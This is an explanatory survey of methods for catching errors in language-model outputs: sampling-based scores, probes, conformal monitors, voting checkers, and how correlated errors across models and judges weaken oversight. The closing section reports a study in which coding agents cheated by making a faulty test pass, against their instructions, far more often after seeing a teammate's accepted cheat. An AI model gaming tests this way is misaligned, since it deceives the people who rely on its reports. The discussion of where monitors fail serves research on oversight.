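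Most leading models now reason at length before answering, which affects both how many errors they make and how much those errors vary. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, sampling each problem eight times and calculating how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. It also reduced the share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct, from 37% to 14%. A monitor for a reasoning model would therefore have fewer errors to find, but repeated sampling would probably expose a smaller share of them.

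Giving more weight to confident samples did not help. Althoubi compared seven weighting methods with plain voting across eight models and five test sets, and none of the 280 combinations was reliably better.

### Cheaper scores and a second model

Sampling adds five to ten times the computation of a single answer, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). To avoid this, in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether its semantic entropy would be high. The probe needs only one run of the model. It is somewhat less accurate than sampling, and because it is trained to predict entropy, it can't be expected to flag an error that the model repeats every time.

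A probe trained on labels of truth can detect invented details better than semantic entropy does. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or invented. On answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained on such labels had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly had 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, had 0.71. The labels contained errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a test with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

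Probes do not always have this advantage. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that simple measures of output confidence detected errors better than probes did in every tested model above 410 million parameters, though the largest had only 7 billion.

A better formula for comparing the same samples is unlikely to help much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on all the pairwise comparisons between a model's samples to estimate the highest AUROC any such formula could reach. Existing methods were already close to that estimate. Comparing the samples with those of a second model raised the attainable AUROC, even when the second model was weaker.

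Xue and colleagues reduced the added computation by calling the second model only when the first model's samples showed intermediate agreement. Their system accepts the answer if the samples agree closely and flags it if they differ widely. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, checking every question raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. The selective system kept 95% of this gain but still called the second model on 72% to 86.5% of questions.

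This design saves computation by skipping the questions that the first model answers most consistently, but self-consistent errors occur on those same questions. A team worried about these errors should send some unanimous answers to the second model too. Tan and colleagues gave a second model the first model's answer and combined probes on the activations of both. On self-consistent errors, with training and test questions from different sets, this raised AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The second model helps only if it does not make the same error (see "How often different models make the same mistake").

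### Turning a score into a decision to investigate

An operator who uses semantic entropy has to decide how much disagreement justifies an investigation. With ten samples, a threshold of 0.4 nats flags an 8–2 split, which scores 0.50, and passes a 9–1 split, which scores 0.33. To find out how many correct answers a threshold will flag, the operator needs calibration data, which are past outputs whose correct labels are known.

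Even then, a false-alarm rate measured on a small set may be too low by chance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the CRC Monitor, named after conformal risk control, a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate within a limit. A separate verifier model scores each step of an output for correctness or safety, and the monitor flags the output the first time a step's score falls below the threshold.

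To set the threshold, the operator takes n good outputs and counts how many of them, k, each candidate threshold would wrongly flag. If ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, the method chooses the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 100 good outputs and a limit of 5%, the formula allows four false alarms, one fewer than 5% of 100. It adds one to both the number of false alarms and the number of outputs to account for the next output, so four false alarms give 5/101, which is below 5%, and five give 6/101, which is above it. If the next output is good and comes from the same source as the other 100, its lowest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 101. The monitor flags it only if that score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/101.

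A lower limit on the false-alarm rate requires more data. The small review team in the earlier example could handle a rate of 0.2%. To meet that limit, the operator needs at least 499 good outputs and a threshold that flags none of them.

The guarantee limits the false-alarm rate to at most ε on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A particular set can give a threshold with a higher rate. In the example with 100 outputs, about 44% of possible sets would lead to an actual false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 2% to one above 10%. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets. An operator who wanted 90% confidence in the 5% limit could allow at most one false alarm among the 100 outputs.

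Neither version guarantees that the monitor catches anything. An operator can instead apply the same method to outputs known to be bad, which gives a guarantee on missed errors but not on false alarms. Calibration cannot add information to the score. If the score were semantic entropy, ten identical wrong answers would get zero, and no threshold could flag them without also flagging every unanimous correct answer.

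Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on mathematics solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, the monitor caught about 75% of Claude's wrong solutions and 80% of Mistral's, according to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. If the false-alarm rate reached that limit, about 29% of the flags on Claude's solutions would be correct, compared with 92% for Mistral's, mostly because Mistral got more problems wrong.

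They also replaced the verifier's score with the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own words, which need almost no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor caught around half of the wrong solutions using these probabilities, compared with more than 90% using the verifier.

All these guarantees assume that future outputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, which in practice means they come from the same mix of tasks, users and model versions. If users bring harder questions or the company updates the model, correct answers may get lower scores and the false-alarm rate may exceed its limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examined 16 cases in which the data changed after calibration. A fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 14 of them, and so did a method that adjusted the threshold as it went along.

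A third method stayed within the limit in all 16 cases by withholding any output whose risk it could not certify. But it needed the correct label for every output, including those it withheld. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* proves that a method that receives labels only for the outputs it releases cannot guarantee staying within the limit under arbitrary changes in the data, unless it releases nothing.

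## Checkers that vote on each output

Comparing a model's answers with one another won't reveal an error that the model makes every time, but a checker may still recognise it. An operator can therefore repeat the check instead of the answer. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2024) proposed a system in which one model writes a draft and several checkers vote on it. Each checker is a separate run of a language model prompted to judge the draft. If enough checkers approve, the system releases the draft. Otherwise it discards the draft and generates a new one. In a 2026 version of the paper, they call the method Repeated Checking with Regeneration.

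Unlike self-consistency, voting by checkers can handle a task with thousands of different acceptable replies, as long as the checkers approve good drafts more often than bad ones. It suits tasks where recognising a bad output is easier than producing a good one.

### From votes to a failure rate

Suppose that n checkers examine each draft and at least k of them must approve. If each checker approves a bad draft with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that a bad draft passes is

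A = Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. The same formula with the approval rate for good drafts gives G, the chance that a good draft passes.

Let b be the share of drafts that are bad. A draft is bad and passes with probability bA, and it is good and passes with probability (1 − b)G. The system releases only drafts that pass, so

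failure rate = bA ÷ (bA + (1 − b)G)

expected number of drafts = 1 ÷ (bA + (1 − b)G)

For example, a model might write one bad draft in ten and need approval from all three checkers to release a draft. If each checker independently approves 20% of bad drafts and 90% of good ones, all three approve a bad draft with probability A = 0.2³ = 0.008 and a good one with probability G = 0.9³ = 0.729. The failure rate among released outputs is 0.0008 ÷ 0.6569, or about 0.12%, and each release takes 1.52 drafts on average. Each draft takes one call to write and three to check, so a released output takes about six model calls.

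| Approvals needed | Failure rate | Model calls per output |
|---|---|---|
| No checkers | 10% | 1 |
| 1 of 1 | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.55% | 4.1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1.2% | 4.5 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.12% | 6.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.08% | 7.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.006% | 11.3 |

Requiring two approvals out of three takes more calls and is less safe than requiring two out of two. Watts and Sokol search the combinations of n and k and keep only those that no other combination beats on both number of calls and failure rate. They also suggest running the checkers one after another and stopping once the result is certain. In the three-checker example, stopping at the first disapproval reduces the average number of calls from 6.1 to 5.4.

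Used as a monitor, the three checkers have a catch rate of 99.2% and a false-alarm rate of 27.1%. Human reviewers couldn't handle so many false alarms, but here each one only requires the system to write and check another draft. This works only while the system can still discard the draft, since it can't take back an email it has already sent.

The formula also requires b to be the share of bad drafts for a single prompt. Suppose the 10% average comes from a model that always answers nine prompts correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. On the tenth prompt, the system keeps writing drafts until a bad one gets three approvals, which takes 125 drafts and 500 calls on average, so the overall failure rate stays at 10%. If the system instead stops after ten rejected drafts and hands the prompt to a person, it releases a bad answer on only 7.7% of the prompts the model always gets wrong.

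The system in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) writes proofs for mathematical olympiad problems. A model checks each proof five times, and the system accepts the proof only if it passes every time. After a failed check, the model revises the proof instead of starting again. When *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested this system, each attempt ended after ten consecutive failed checks or 30 rounds of revision, and the system was allowed up to 100 attempts at a problem. It found no acceptable proof for two problems.

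### Two small tests and a large extrapolation

Watts and Sokol tested their method on two prompts. In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a problem about a quadratic equation, and a scripted reply then insisted on a wrong answer. In the other, a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a piece of information confidential. They first measured how often the checkers approved good and bad drafts, then ran the system until it had released 1,000 outputs.

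| | Maths problem | Confidential information |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Approval rate for bad drafts | 21% | 18% |
| Approval rate for good drafts | 73% | 95% |
| Drafts written for 1,000 outputs | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Failure rate predicted from average approval rates | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Failure rate predicted from each draft's own approval rate | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured failure rate | 15.6% | 3.2% |

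Both tests used six checkers and a threshold of four. In the 2024 version of the paper, four disapprovals reject a draft, so three approvals are enough to pass it. The 2026 version describes the threshold as four approvals, but under that rule the formula would predict 3.7% failures on the maths problem instead of 15.5%. The tests evidently followed the 2024 rule.

For the chatbot, Watts and Sokol estimate that achieving a failure rate of 0.2% would cost 7.7 times as much as an unchecked reply. By their formula, this corresponds to three checkers that must all approve a draft. They also extrapolate to a failure rate of one in a trillion, at 41 times the cost of an unchecked reply. This extrapolation assumes that a checker has the same 18.4% chance of approving any bad draft. As they acknowledge, some bad drafts are more convincing than others, and these are the ones that get through.

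The second estimate gives each sampled draft its own approval rate. Reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion then takes 160 times as much compute as an unchecked reply for the chatbot, and 109 times as much for the maths problem, up from 50. But the chatbot estimate still relies on only 50 drafts, 11 of them bad. A sample of 50 would miss a type of bad draft that makes up 1% of all drafts about 60% of the time. If every checker approved that type, the failure rate could never fall below about 1.3%, which is more than ten billion times the extrapolated rate.

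Watts and Sokol prove that failures fall exponentially with cost if the output that checkers are most likely to approve is good. They concede that nobody can fully guarantee this condition with so many possible outputs.

### When another check stops helping

Bad drafts that pass one check are, on average, harder to catch than those that fail it. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates this effect for a series of checks that must all approve a draft. In one example, each check passes 30% of bad drafts on average, and two verdicts on the same bad draft have a correlation of 0.3. The second check passes 51% of the bad drafts that passed the first, and the fifth passes 74% of those that passed the first four.

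| Checks that must all approve | Failure rate if checks are independent | Failure rate with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

An operator who assumed independence would underestimate failures by a factor of 20 with five checks and about 3,000 with ten. This is the variance effect in the Eckhardt–Lee formula, extended from two checks to many. These figures are calculated from chosen values and assume that good drafts always pass. In another of Han's examples, checkers also reject a third of the good drafts, and they reject some good drafts much more often than others. The share of released outputs that are correct then peaks at 78.7% with five checks and falls to 62% with 20, because the later checks remove good drafts faster than the remaining bad ones.

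If some bad drafts pass every check, adding more checkers can't remove them. In the earlier example, where one draft in ten is bad, suppose a tenth of the bad drafts always pass. The failure rate then can't go below 1.1% for any choice of n and k.

Real checkers show a similar pattern on some tasks. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used the verdicts of eight LLM judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B to compare a single judge call with a majority vote of nine. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the vote raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges, and majority voting makes such answers more likely to pass.

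Iyengar shows that voting makes the accepted answers on a task less reliable exactly when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers (A) by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones (G). This happened on MATH-500, where the factors were 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for correct ones. On GPQA, voting reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased that of correct answers by 7%. With 64 drafts per question, this raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

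Votes also use computation that could produce more drafts. Iyengar compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between drafts and judge calls, when a judge call uses as much as a draft. On MATH-500, one judge per draft scored within 0.1 points of the best division, while nine scored 1.7 points below it. On GPQA, one judge scored 2.6 points below the best division and nine scored 3.8 below, so the best number was in between. No fixed rule worked in every case, and Iyengar recommends using a small sample of labelled outputs to choose the number of drafts and judges.

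Checking can make a system less useful if nothing replaces the rejected outputs. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, an agent that made a single attempt solved 32.5% of the problems. Filtering its repairs through a model-based checker reduced this to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs.

An operator also has to measure the checkers again after changing the model that writes the drafts. On one set of programming problems, GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong programs than the small model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of its wrong programs passed the standard tests, compared with 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's.

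Han recommends measuring correlation on the generator's own errors, because other errors may be easier to catch. Two verdicts on each known bad draft are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding out whether some bad drafts always pass takes far more verdicts. In a simulation, five verdicts per draft could hardly distinguish drafts that always passed from drafts that passed 97% of the time, but 50 could. If the correlation is high, Han advises spending on a different kind of check instead of more votes. Using different models does not guarantee independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

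### A claim that voting tolerates a correlation of 0.99

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much more optimistic claim about voting. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, they report that their system reduced errors from 5% of actions to 3.4 per million, the defect rate in the manufacturing standard that the paper is named after. The system divides a job into small actions, such as reading the line items on an invoice, and has five agents attempt each one. A program groups answers with similar meanings and selects the largest group, adding up to eight more agents if the vote is contested.

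If each agent errs with probability p and the errors are independent, the binomial formula gives P, the chance that most of the agents are wrong. For five agents with p = 0.05, P is 0.12%. To allow for error correlation, Patel and colleagues assume that all agents succeed or fail together with probability ρ, and otherwise err independently. The error rate is then at most

(1 − ρ)P + ρp

Adding agents reduces P but leaves ρp unchanged. With ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.05, ρp is 0.5%, or 5,000 errors per million, however many agents vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar minimum error rate remains under uniform positive correlation even if a system combines the answers optimally.

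But Patel and colleagues state that a system of 11 agents can meet the target with a correlation of up to about 0.99. Setting their bound equal to a target error rate T and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (T − P) ÷ (p − P)

The paper's formula, (p − T) ÷ (p − P), gives one minus the correct result. With 13 agents, the highest correlation that meets the target is about 0.00005. With the 11 agents in the paper's example, P is 5.8 per million, so the system misses the target even if the errors are independent.

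Patel and colleagues also report three measured correlations. Their bound gives the following error rates for agents that each err 5% of the time.

| Correlation | Agents | Five votes | 13 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent (hypothetical) | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| 0.08 | Different model families | 0.51% | 0.40% |
| 0.18 | One model, varied sampling randomness | 0.99% | 0.90% |
| 0.42 | One model | 2.17% | 2.10% |

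At the lowest measured correlation, 13 agents would make more than 1,000 times as many errors as the target allows. Five agents would still reduce errors about tenfold, but adding another eight would achieve little. Fewer errors would remain if actions varied gradually in difficulty than if all agents failed together. With a beta distribution of error rates, a common way to model such variation, a correlation of 0.1 would leave an error rate of about 0.06%, still about 170 times the target.

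The reported rate of 3.4 errors per million appears to be calculated rather than measured. In an appendix, Patel and colleagues write that their defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". For 13 agents, however, the formula gives 1.0 per million, not 3.4. Observing even ten errors at a rate of 3.4 per million would take about three million actions with known correct results.

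Their voting results also fit poorly with independent errors. They report contested votes on 11% of actions, but independent agents that each err 5% of the time would split three to two on only about 2%. The higher rate may be because some actions were much harder than others, or because the program counted answers with the same meaning as different. The printed procedure also ends the vote as soon as three of the first five agents agree, so extra agents could not correct an error shared by three of those five.

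### A million steps without an error

Voting can achieve extremely low error rates when the task suits it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model.

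Each call to the model handles one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system collects answers until one has three more votes than any other, so most moves need only three calls and disputed moves get more. The whole solution still took more than three million calls.

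If a single answer is wrong with probability e, and all wrong answers are identical, the chance that a lead of k votes selects the correct answer is

1 ÷ (1 + (e ÷ (1 − e))ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing the puzzle is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. With an error rate of 1%, a lead of three would give only a 34% chance of completing it, but a lead of four would raise that to 99%. Because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, the total cost grows only as s × ln s.

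This calculation treats errors on the same move as independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would have contained about ten errors, enough to rule out a strong correlation but not a weak one.

The system also discards suspect answers before counting votes. It rejects responses that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the text fragments a model generates), and asks again rather than trying to repair them. The error rate rose to roughly 10% for responses longer than about 700 tokens. In one long response, the model treated a disk underneath another as free to move and found several legal moves, even though the instructions specified only one. It then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

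Suspect answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It helped more by reducing shared errors. If errors had been independent, at most one or two moves would have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The number was much higher when long responses were allowed and a program repaired their format, and discarding suspect answers reduced it.

One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The position was written as three lists of disks, and in some responses the model read a list from the wrong end, taking disk 14 for the top of a stack when disk 2 was on top. These responses all contained the same illegal move, but they gave the resulting position in two different ways. Since an answer included both the move and the position, the wrong votes were split between two candidates, and the correct answer eventually won.

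Several features of the puzzle suit voting. Every step has exactly one correct answer under the given strategy, and a program can tell whether two answers match. The correct answers are known in advance, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate and choose the lead an answer needed to win before paying for the full run. The steps are similar in difficulty, and the error rate stayed about the same as they added disks. Each call also handles only one step, which keeps answers comparable. If a call had to produce many moves, two responses would rarely match completely, and the cost of reaching a clear lead would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

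Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. They wanted to test whether models could follow a known plan for a very long time, not whether the models could devise one. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to divide a multiplication problem into parts. This system solved all the tested problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

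Many other tasks lack these features. Routing a customer's complaint, one of the uses that Patel and colleagues describe, may have no single correct answer. A long task may contain a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes will select that wrong answer 77% of the time. One such step among a million would probably have ruined the solution.

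## How often different models make the same mistake

If one model usually gets a step wrong, a model from another company can correct it only if it has not learned the same error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

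### Shared wrong answers

For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if the models had picked at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

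These rates matter to an operator who flags every question on which two models differ. When both models are wrong, this check misses the error only if they give the same answer. On Helm, it would miss 60% of these joint errors instead of a third.

Assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly across the options sets a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 75% of the models that erred chose one option, 15% another and 10% the last, two unrelated models that both erred would also match about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Comparing two models' answers misses a shared error whatever its cause, but if the cause is a tempting option, a third model will probably choose it too.

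Wrong answers from two models matched more often when the same company had made both, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the wrong answers of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than those of two average models, even if different companies had made them.

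Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

When models make similar judgements, someone who depends on many separate checks is more likely to fail all of them. In a simulation based on the résumé ratings, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so not every rejection was an error.

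### Separating similarity from accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. To compare pairs fairly, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement rate expected from two independent models that have the same accuracies as the models being compared and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA has a maximum of 1. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often.

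Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right by chance on 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on 0.2² ÷ 3 = 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 75%, CAPA is (75 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or 0.28. Two models that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.3% by chance, so an observed agreement of 93% also gives a CAPA of about 0.28, even though their raw agreement is much higher than the first pair's.

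An older measure, error consistency, also corrects for accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, this chance is about 50%, whereas comparing only their top choices would show complete disagreement.

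Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On two sets of difficult questions, similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so question difficulty does not explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a few models with an unusual architecture were not clear exceptions to it.

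Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and neither shows why the errors converge. But both found that they do, which is a problem for monitoring. As errors become rarer, operators have more reason to rely on models to find them, and the remaining errors are more likely to be ones the checking model shares.

### Judges that share the errors they grade

An LLM judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

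For example, suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a model is right on 60%. Both are wrong on 15% of questions, and only the model is right on 5%. If their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge accepts the 55% of answers on which both are right and another 9% on which both make the same mistake, so it estimates the model's accuracy at 64%. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the estimate would be 60%, which is correct. Used as a monitor, the judge would catch 77.5% of the model's wrong answers in the first case and 87.5% in the second.

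Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges graded written answers. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, and each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it by CAPA. The average correlation was 0.84. Some of this reflected real differences in accuracy, since more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

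*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports the same pattern for models that check solutions. They too often accepted wrong solutions from themselves or from models in their own family. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from being checked by a model from another family, and the gain shrank as the two models' solutions became more similar.

A judge that rarely flags errors in a closely related model may therefore be missing them. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates against ground truth for each pair of judge and model, because a judge may work better on some models than on others.

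### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes Spiro already knew. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. It barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

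Unlike a shared wrong answer on an exam, a shared forecasting error isn't necessarily a mistake by either model. If an event has a 30% chance of happening and it happens, two models that both forecast 30% have the same error of −0.7, and better judgement would not have avoided it. Each error is the forecast minus the same outcome, so surprising outcomes are enough to make the models' errors correlate.

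This effect can be large enough to produce Spiro's figure. Suppose many events each have a 30% chance of happening, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If two forecasters independently misjudge the chance by about 10 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.1²), or 0.95. If they misjudge it by about 25 points, the correlation is still 0.77. The résumé ratings have a milder version of this problem because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings.

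Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from a 2014 study that used different questions. Two other results are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Much of their error was also avoidable, since the Metaculus community, whose members could follow the news, had an average squared error of only 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models.

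Monitors usually judge something that has already happened, so luck affects their accuracy less. But evidence missing from a transcript can have the same effect as a surprise, misleading every monitor that reads only that transcript. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that payment monitors reading the same record wrongly approved the same payments. In the same paper, requiring approvals based on two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at equal safety.

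### What a panel of models is worth

Researchers often summarise the dependence in a panel as a number of effective votes. For n members whose errors have an average correlation r:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the correlation between judges (r) was 0.39, so the average of their votes was only as steady as the average of 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or 2.6.

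| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy compared with single members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.2 points above the best on one test, below it on three others |
| 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 | Above every member |
| Ten copies of one forecasting model | 0.68 | 1.4 | No better than one copy |

The second row comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops. The third comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). By the same formula, Spiro's three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, slightly less than the 1.3 that Spiro gives, though part of the dependence between them is due to surprising outcomes.

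Kohli also found that when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their votes had been independent. Panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same material, but the calculation treats annotators as interchangeable, which hides any errors that particular people tend to share.

The effective number can still make a large panel look safer than it is, because it uses only pairwise correlations. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. Chen proves that groups of models with identical accuracies and pairwise correlations can fail all at once at different rates. Because the measured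 rate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a wrong official answer would count as a failure by every model.

Low agreement between monitors can mean that they are weak. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 monitors from nine model families on programs, some of which contained deliberate faults. The better a monitor was at finding the faults, the more its scores on faulty programs agreed with those of the other monitors. Good monitors agree because they find the real faults. Weak monitors often disagree because they make different mistakes, so choosing the monitors that agree least can produce a panel of weak ones.

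In Jha's tests, pairing a monitor with one from another family worked no better than pairing it with an equally capable one from the same family. No panel clearly beat the best single monitor. By contrast, changing the prompt of one small model more than tripled its score, from 0.069 to 0.228. The score is AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates up to 10%, where chance is 0.05. These monitors had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. The measured effect of family was also unstable. A difference in agreement was statistically significant with the original 22 monitors but not after two more were added.

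Much of the apparent conflict over panels comes from the choice of baseline. Koran and colleagues, whose data Jha reused, found that 94.6% of their varied five-monitor panels beat a single call to a stronger model at about the same cost. Jha compared each panel with its own best member, which is harder to beat. A team needs labelled examples to identify that member and use it alone. Without them, a panel at least keeps the team from relying on the worst member alone.

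### Agents that see one another's work

Models can also lose independence while they work if they see one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

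Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

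Two agents can fail together much more often when one sees the other's work. If each cheats 9% of the time, independently, both cheat on 0.8% of tasks. If the second sees the first one's accepted work and then cheats 86% of the time, both cheat on 7.7% of tasks, almost ten times as many. The Eckhardt–Lee formula does not include this effect because it assumes that the programmers never communicate.

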